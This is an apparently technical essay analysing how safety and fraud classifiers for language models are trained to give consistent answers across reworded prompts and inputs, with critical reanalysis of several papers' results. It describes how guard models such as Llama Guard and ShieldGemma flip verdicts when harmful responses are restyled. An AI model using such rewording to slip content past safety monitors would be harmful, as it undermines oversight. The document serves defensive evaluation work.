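| Always "yes" | 62 | 100 | 77 | 100% |
| Trained on public data | 90.8 | 46.0 | 61.1 | Under 10% |
| Generated contrasts added | 75.9 | 95.0 | 84.4 | About 50% |
| After merging models | 92.0 | 85.7 | 88.7 | About 12% |

The base model's F1 of 0 makes the improvement look larger than it is. That model never output "yes", perhaps only because its scores were too low for the 0.5 threshold. It was correct on 37.8% of the texts, so about 62% of them must match their question. A classifier that always output "yes" would therefore reach an F1 of 77, well above the 61.1 of the model trained on public data, even though the latter clearly distinguishes between texts that match and texts that don't.

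The generated contrasts raised F1 by 23.3 points, but much of this came from the model outputting "yes" more often. Out of every 1,000 texts, about 622 match their question and 378 don't. The model trained on public data outputs "yes" for roughly 286 of the matching texts and 30 to 40 of the others. With the generated data, it outputs "yes" for about 591 of the matching texts and 190 of the others. Always outputting "yes" would score 50% on the average of the accuracies for matching and non-matching texts. The generated data raises this average only from about 68% to 73%.

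This result is disappointing for examples meant to teach fine distinctions. The non-matching texts in this test are harmful in a closely related way, such as a text about kidnapping paired with a question about physical violence. Flagging half of them is clearly overflow. The problem might be mostly poor calibration, which a higher threshold would fix, but the comparison doesn't include AUROC, so we can't tell.

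The final step merges the weights of three models, with a share of 0.6 for the model trained on all the data, 0.3 for the one trained only on public data and 0.1 for a general instruction-following model. This lowered the false alarm rate to about 12% and raised the averaged accuracy to about 87%. Most of the gain came from merging a model that predicted "yes" too often with one that predicted it too rarely. The general model probably contributed little, because adding it alone to the model trained on all the data raised F1 only from 84.4 to 84.6.

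The final classifier reached an F1 of 91.3 on a separate test set, written by different language models from those that wrote the training data. GPT-OSS-Safeguard, a 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, reached 94.1. So a small model that answers with a single token can apply detailed criteria nearly as well as a much larger one.

However, ten of the twelve broad areas in the test have a counterpart in the training data, though no narrow category corresponds exactly. Going from "indiscriminate weapons" to "WMDs" is a much smaller change than going from harm to "Is the user French?", so a high score doesn't rule out sticking on questions unrelated to safety.

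These scores also don't measure agreement across paraphrases. Training samples its questions at random, but the test uses one fixed question for each of its 90 categories at all levels. *Shieldstral* says varied templates keep the model robust when users change their wording, but neither its main results nor its appendices test this. A classifier with an F1 of 91.3 on these questions could still change many of its answers if someone rephrased the questions.

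The results also don't show which part of the training data helped, because each comparison changes several things at once. The public data already include contrasting questions, so adding the generated data compares coarse contrasts with a mix of coarse and fine ones, rather than testing contrasts against none. No version was trained on a single wording or without reversed questions.

Separating these effects would take four training runs on the same texts, with one wording or many and with or without contrasting questions. If the argument above is right, rewordings should mainly improve agreement between paraphrases, and contrasting questions should mainly improve answers to new questions. Testing the existing classifier for consistency requires no new training, only paraphrases of its 90 questions and, for images, reversed versions of those questions.

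## Training a classifier to agree with itself

Training on several wordings requires a correct label for every example, and it rewards consistency only indirectly. Developers can also reward consistency directly by running the classifier on several versions of the same prompt and training it to give them all the same answer. This needs no new labels, so the developers of a fraud classifier could train it on every message their service receives. However, the classifier can also be rewarded for giving every version the same wrong answer.

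### The cheapest way to agree

Suppose a fraud request has a log-odds score of 3 under one wording and −1 under another. A common penalty for such differences is a symmetric version of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. With two possible answers, and p₁ and p₂ as the probabilities of "yes", it simplifies to:

½ (p₁ − p₂)(s₁ − s₂)

Here the penalty is 1.37. Training could reduce it by moving the two scores closer together or by adding 7 to both. Adding 7 would make the scores 10 and 6, which are just as far apart, but both probabilities would be above 0.99 and the penalty would be only 0.005. A classifier that added 7 to every score would be almost perfectly consistent because it would answer "yes" to nearly everything.

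In *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, a medical model trained only on the symmetric KL penalty answered "Yes" to every question, and its accuracy fell to chance. Adding a loss for correct answers, which requires labels, prevented this. With both losses, the flip rate on 158 questions fell from 14.6% to 4.4%, while accuracy went from 84.2% to 82.3%, a difference of three questions.

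Zhou, He and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt Consistency for Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, trained a model to answer consistently without using labels. Their method, *swarm distillation*, repeatedly picks two prompts for the same text and trains the model to bring its answer under one closer to its answer under the other. To keep the model from giving every text the same answer, they trained only a very small adapter and used Fleiss' kappa to decide when to stop. Unlike raw agreement, kappa falls when nearly all the answers are the same.

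They tested this on 11 datasets with T0, the early model that Webson and Pavlick also studied. Accuracy, computed from probabilities averaged over all prompts, rose on nine datasets, by up to 10.6 percentage points. On WSC, which asks whether a pronoun refers to a given phrase, accuracy fell from 69.2% to 58.3% while kappa rose from 0.255 to 0.462. An earlier checkpoint from the same run was better than the original model, but selecting by kappa led to a later one. Kappa can be used to detect a model that gives every example the same answer, but not one whose prompts agree on the wrong answers.

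*On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (Cao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) found a similar trade-off in three Llama 2 chat models. Swarm distillation slightly reduced the spread in performance across paraphrases but also lowered average performance by 0.2 to 2.7 points. The paper tested open-ended answers, so this is only weak evidence about classifiers.

### A vote among five prompts

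Hejabi and colleagues designed Flip-Flop Consistency to increase agreement without this loss of performance. It finds the model's most common answer across different wordings of a prompt, then trains the model to give that answer for every wording. They reasoned that an answer a model gives under most wordings is more likely to be correct.

Suppose the fraud classifier reads one message under five wordings, and "yes" and "no" together have all the probability:

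| Wording | P("yes") | Log-odds score | Vote | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 2.20 | "yes" | Confident |
| B | 0.80 | 1.39 | "yes" | Confident |
| C | 0.70 | 0.85 | "yes" | Confident |
| D | 0.60 | 0.41 | "yes" | Unsure |
| E | 0.20 | −1.39 | "no" | Dissenting |

With the settings that Hejabi and colleagues used for StoryCloze, a dataset with five prompts, the method works as follows:

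1. "Yes" wins the vote by four to one and becomes the training label.
2. The main loss is the ordinary cross-entropy for that label, averaged over all five wordings. Here it is 0.56.
3. The three wordings that favour "yes" most strongly form the confident group. Their average probability of "yes" is 0.80, and a second loss pulls D and E towards it. The weight of this loss grows with the gap between the groups. Here the weight is 0.064 and the weighted loss is 0.03.
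4. A third loss draws the three confident wordings towards each other. It adds only 0.001.

If all five wordings confidently give the same answer, only the first and last losses apply. The method skips an example if no answer has a majority, but this never happens with two possible answers and an odd number of prompts. For a yes/no classifier, a three-to-two vote therefore produces a training label just as a unanimous one does.

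The cross-entropy makes up about 95% of the loss in this example, and the experiments also suggest that most of the improvement comes from training on the label that wins the vote. Training on that label alone raised agreement by 11.68 percentage points on average, compared with 11.62 for the full method. It raised mean F1 by 8.36 points, compared with 8.94 for the full method.

### Where the gains came from

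Hejabi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on each of the 11 datasets that Zhou and colleagues had used, with 4 to 15 prompts per dataset. The full Flip-Flop Consistency method raised average agreement from 66.9% to 78.5% and average F1 from 47.5 to 56.5. Swarm distillation on the same model lowered agreement by 0.38 points and raised F1 by 1.40 points. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Flip-Flop Consistency raised agreement by 14.21 points and F1 by 7.98 points.

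These averages conceal large differences between the datasets. The table shows six of them for the Qwen model. The second column is the F1 of the majority labels before training, measured on separate validation texts:

| Dataset | F1 of majority labels | Agreement | Mean F1 across prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| StoryCloze (choose an ending) | 89.2 | 85.2 → 97.3 | 85.4 → 96.3 |
| HellaSwag (choose one of four endings) | 37.8 | 50.9 → 77.0 | 35.4 → 70.3 |
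| RTE (does one text follow from another?) | 83.1 | 85.1 → 93.4 | 77.9 → 81.6 |
| CB (entailment, three classes) | 35.8 | 46.7 → 50.3 | 31.7 → 31.8 |
| WSC (what does a pronoun refer to?) | 38.7 | 74.3 → 75.2 | 42.4 → 41.7 |
| WiC (same word meaning?) | 1.2 | 85.0 → 87.0 | 11.5 → 10.0 |

Of the yes/no tasks (RTE, WSC and WiC), only RTE clearly improved. The largest gain was on HellaSwag, which has four options. This fits the method's assumption that wrong answers are scattered while the right one recurs. A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so all errors fall on it and it can easily win a vote.

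On CB, agreement rose by 3.5 points and F1 hardly changed. The majority labels were poor, and 21% of the validation texts had no majority at all. The test set contains only 56 texts, so small changes there mean little.

Where the method works, it seems to raise accuracy and also make prompts share more of their remaining errors, as one would expect from training them to agree. If we treat F1 on StoryCloze as roughly equal to accuracy, independent errors would give 75% agreement before training and 93% after. The observed agreement is 85% before and 97% after, so kappa for errors rises from about 0.41 to 0.62.

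The improvement also extends to prompts not seen in training. On RTE and three other entailment datasets, Hejabi and colleagues trained on some of the prompts and tested on five others. Agreement and F1 generally rose, and they rose more with more training prompts. Results on one dataset dipped slightly when the number of training prompts went from 5 to 10. They recovered with 15, but those include the five test prompts, so the recovery doesn't show generalization.

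They also tested each trained model on datasets it hadn't been trained on. Across 80 pairs of training and test datasets, F1 rose in 74 and agreement in 64, with average gains of 7.61 and 7.49 points. They left out CB, WSC and WiC as training datasets because the method had worked poorly there, so the pairs include only models that the method had already improved. Those eight models gained 12.5 points in F1 on their own datasets. The F1 gain on other datasets was about 60% as large, which suggests that part of the improvement came from handling prompts and answer options better in general.

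In this study, the model's internal representations of the different prompts also became more alike on 10 of 11 datasets, unlike in Aissi and colleagues' games. On RTE, their average cosine similarity rose from 0.947 to 0.988, but the two classes moved slightly further apart, so the model had not simply started to represent every text the same way.

Hejabi and colleagues call the method unsupervised because the training loss uses no correct answers. But they chose the settings separately for each dataset and kept the checkpoint with the best F1 on labelled validation texts. Developers without labels would have to choose the settings and checkpoint another way, and Zhou and colleagues' result on WSC shows that choosing without labels can give very poor results.

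### When most wordings are wrong

WiC shows that training on majority votes can reinforce an error. Before training, 99.6% of the validation texts had a majority label, but the F1 of these labels was 1.2, which means the vote missed about 99% of the texts whose correct answer was "yes". Training on those labels made the model answer "no" even more consistently. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, agreement on WiC also rose, from 59.5% to 65.1%, while F1 fell from 35.4 to 29.8.

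Whether a majority vote improves accuracy depends on how often the individual prompts are right. If each of five prompts has an independent 70% chance of being right about a text, the majority is right 84% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, the majority is right only 32% of the time. The same classifier can have 70% accuracy per prompt on ordinary phishing requests and 40% on an unfamiliar scam. Training it on the vote would then make it more accurate on the phishing requests and less accurate on the scam.

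A vote also ignores the probability behind each answer. Suppose a harmless message gets a probability of 0.55 for "yes" under three wordings and 0.05 under two others. "Yes" wins by three to two, but the average probability is only 0.35, which gives the correct answer, "no". On CB, WSC and WiC, the three datasets where Flip-Flop Consistency did worst with Qwen, swarm distillation reached a higher F1. Swarm distillation pulls the predictions for different prompts towards their average, which may be part of the reason, though two of the three test sets have fewer than 100 texts.

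### Rewording the text being judged

Pinneri and Louizos kept the prompt fixed and reworded the input text. They used safety classifiers that their developers had already fine-tuned: two sizes each of Llama Guard 3, IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1 and Google's ShieldGemma. The input texts were chatbot responses based on ToxiGen, a dataset of toxic and harmless statements about groups of people.

A small language model, Qwen 1.5 with 4 billion parameters, wrote the rewordings and then judged whether each one preserved the meaning. Its judgments were not very reliable. On sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, only 64% of those it accepted were similar enough to count as equivalent. Accepting only its most confident judgments raised this to 92%, but then it missed 93% of the equivalent pairs. One published example treats "Prevent any unauthorized access." as a rewording of "Don't let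 anyone in." The first is an ordinary security rule, but the second could be a call to keep out a group of people, so a safety classifier might reasonably score them differently.

For each response, the method turns the scores of all its rewordings into one target, then trains the classifier to bring every rewording's probability closer to that target. Suppose five rewordings have log-odds scores for "safe" of −1, −0.8, −0.5, 1 and 3. The choice of target can decide the class:

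| Target | Probability of "safe" | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the probabilities | 0.53 | Safe |
| Median | 0.38 | Unsafe |
| Skew-aware | 0.31 | Unsafe |

The *skew-aware* target, which Pinneri and Louizos introduced, first checks whether the scores have a long tail on one side. It uses the quartiles Q₁ and Q₃, the values a quarter and three quarters of the way through the sorted scores:

skewness = (Q₁ + Q₃ − 2 × median) / (Q₃ − Q₁)

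In the example, this is (−0.8 + 1 + 1) / 1.8 ≈ 0.67, so the long tail is on the safe side and the method uses the lower quartile, −0.8, as its target. If the long tail is on the unsafe side, it uses the upper quartile. For roughly symmetric scores, it uses the 40th percentile.

This target isn't always the stricter choice, although Pinneri and Louizos call it conservative. If every sign in the example were reversed, the mean would be 0.47 and the skew-aware target 0.69, so the method would train the classifier to call the response safe despite two low scores. The target stays close to the main cluster of scores, so training on it will reinforce an error that most of the rewordings share.

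The mean target often produced the lowest flip rates, but Pinneri and Louizos found that it did so by pushing scores towards "safe". In some models, no responses remained in the confidently unsafe band. Both the mean and median targets lowered accuracy on BeaverTails, a separate set of chatbot responses with human safety labels, while the skew-aware target raised it on average.

### Did the flip rate really fall by half?

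In Pinneri and Louizos's three bands, a response's original probability of being safe is below 0.25 (confidently unsafe), 0.25 to 0.75 (ambiguous) or above 0.75 (confidently safe). The table gives the flip rate in each band before training, then the average of the bands and the BeaverTails accuracy before and after, all in percent:

| Model | Unsafe | Ambiguous | Safe | Average flip rate | Accuracy |
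|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.00 | 83.33 | 0.25 | 44.53 → 24.66 | 72.49 → 74.54 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75.00 | 76.92 | 0.80 | 50.91 → 18.18 | 68.72 → 72.03 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 60.00 | 23.55 | 0.06 | 27.87 → 9.14 | 80.77 → 82.89 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 35.71 | 48.58 | 0.77 | 28.36 → 15.21 | 79.94 → 79.81 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.90 | 50.00 | 0.58 | 29.82 → 15.65 | 47.73 → 49.06 |
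| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.12 | 51.35 | 0.49 | 34.99 → 6.54 | 47.96 → 49.12 |

The average flip rate fell by 58% across the six models, and accuracy rose by about 1.6 points. ShieldGemma stayed below 50% accuracy throughout, so its greater consistency is of little use at this threshold.

The average ignores the size of the bands, and some of the published averages don't match the figures for the bands. For the trained Llama Guard 8B, the three bands average 27.84%, not the published 24.66%, and for the trained Granite Guardian 8B they average 5.27%, not 9.14%.

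The more serious problem is that the average flip rate can fall without any answer changing. Temperature scaling divides every log-odds score by the same number, so no score crosses zero and every response keeps its class. Yet scaling alone reduced Llama Guard 8B's average flip rate from 44.53% to 20.31%, a larger drop than training achieved, by moving responses between bands. For example, if five of six responses in the ambiguous band flip, that band's rate is 83%. If scaling then moves ten stable responses from the safe band into the ambiguous one, the rate drops to 5 in 16, or 31%.

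Pinneri and Louizos also report flip rates with the responses split only at the actual threshold of 0.5, which temperature scaling can't affect:

| Model | Originally judged unsafe | Originally judged safe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 59.09 → 50.00 | 0.54 → 1.59 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 79.49 → 36.78 | 1.29 → 2.90 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 79.66 → 65.35 | 1.48 → 2.33 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 67.44 → 46.84 | 4.28 → 3.63 |
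| ShieldGemma 9B | 59.38 → 35.71 | 1.09 → 1.78 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 63.64 → 33.80 | 0.84 → 3.56 |

Responses judged unsafe flip less often after training, but those judged safe flip more often in five of the six models, so the overall effect depends on the size of each group. If Llama Guard 8B judges 20% of the responses unsafe both before and after training, its overall flip rate falls from 12.3% to 11.3%. If it judges only 5% unsafe, the rate rises from 3.5% to 4.0%. The paper gives no counts, but the second case looks more likely because a flip rate of 0.25% in the confidently safe band requires nearly 400 responses there, while a rate of 59.09% would result from 13 flips among 22 responses.

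Training made the scores of many rewordings more similar. For example, "Let's move on to another topic." scored 0.72 before training, while a plain refusal scored 0.96. After training, they scored 0.93 and 0.94. This is an improvement in stability, even though neither sentence changed class.

The gain in accuracy is harder to interpret. The classifiers may have got better at telling safe from unsafe responses, or they may only have become stricter, which would raise accuracy if they were too lenient before. The skew-aware target may have made them stricter by lowering scores overall. Pinneri and Louizos argue that the gain shows a change in what the model has learned, because temperature scaling can't change the class assigned to any response. But adding a constant to every score can change the class. AUROC would help to separate the two explanations, but the paper doesn't report it.

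### Unseen styles

To test whether the training generalizes, Pinneri and Louizos had the responses rewritten in four styles that were absent from the training data: Shakespearean, legalese, overly dramatic and pirate talk. They conclude that the trained models flip significantly less often on these styles. The table only partly supports this:

| Model | Unsafe | Ambiguous | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
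| Llama Guard 3 8B | 58.33 → 37.04 | 84.21 → 74.58 | 6.47 → 10.04 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 84.85 → 27.27 | 91.30 → 82.26 | 13.26 → 17.04 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 20.00 → 16.67 | 68.94 → 72.03 | 18.90 → 26.85 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 27.27 → 16.67 | 88.08 → 78.39 | 49.44 → 30.29 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 42.31 → 18.18 | 84.44 → 55.96 | 9.69 → 3.97 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 54.55 → 25.00 | 90.70 → 56.34 | 11.52 → 10.18 |

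The rate fell in 14 of the 18 cells, but three of the four increases were in the confidently safe band. That band probably contains most of the responses, so those three models may well have become less consistent overall. The two ShieldGemma models and the smaller Granite Guardian improved in every band. These rates also depend on how training moved responses between bands.

A flip from "safe" to "unsafe" can also correct an earlier error. Some of the original responses were toxic, and a classifier that wrongly called one safe would be right to flag its pirate version. Without safety labels for these texts, readers can't tell from the table which flips are corrections and which are false alarms.

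### Checks on accuracy and direction

Developers who train for agreement can catch most of these problems with a modest number of labelled texts. They can detect a drift towards "safe" by computing accuracy separately for safe and unsafe texts at the deployed threshold. Overall accuracy can stay high despite this drift if unsafe texts are rare. For example, if 5% of the texts are unsafe, a classifier that labels everything safe is perfectly consistent and 95% accurate.

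Before training, developers can check whether a vote would entrench errors by labeling texts on which the prompts disagree, because the vote will change those answers most directly. If the fraud classifier's prompts disagree on 15% of messages, the majority could be right on 90% of all messages and still be wrong on half of the disputed ones. Texts on which every prompt is wrong never appear among the disagreements, so developers also need to label a random sample to find them.

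Accuracy can still miss a classifier that has become less sensitive to meaning. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, demonstrated this with BERT and RoBERTa on the entailment dataset MNLI. They trained both to keep their answers when synonyms replaced words in the text. They then used a program to search for synonym swaps that changed a prediction, and for antonym swaps that should have changed it but didn't. The table shows how often each search succeeded, in percent, so lower is better:

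| Model and training | Synonym changes the answer | Antonym fails to change it | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, normal | 36.6 | 57.5 | 84.0 |
| BERT, synonyms | 10.6 | 63.3 | 83.8 |
| BERT, synonyms and antonyms | 25.7 | 34.3 | 84.7 |
| RoBERTa, normal | 30.9 | 55.9 | 87.7 |
| RoBERTa, synonyms | 10.0 | 67.2 | 86.2 |
| RoBERTa, synonyms and antonyms | 27.5 | 33.0 | 87.4 |

Synonym training made both models much more stable, but also more likely to miss a reversal of meaning. BERT's accuracy fell by only 0.2 points, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. Because an antonym swap doesn't always change the correct answer, the absolute rates are unreliable, but the comparison between models is still useful.

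In the rows with both kinds of swap, Chen and colleagues added a loss that moves the representation of a text closer to that of its synonym version and farther from that of its antonym version. This greatly reduced the missed reversals and kept part of the gain in stability.

Developers could build a similar check into Flip-Flop Consistency by including reversed questions in the vote and counting a "no" to those as a vote for fraud. A classifier that says "yes" to everything or ignores the question would then contradict itself. Neither Hejabi and colleagues nor Pinneri and Louizos tried this. It would require no additional labels, but the majority could still be wrong if most of the prompts led to the same error.
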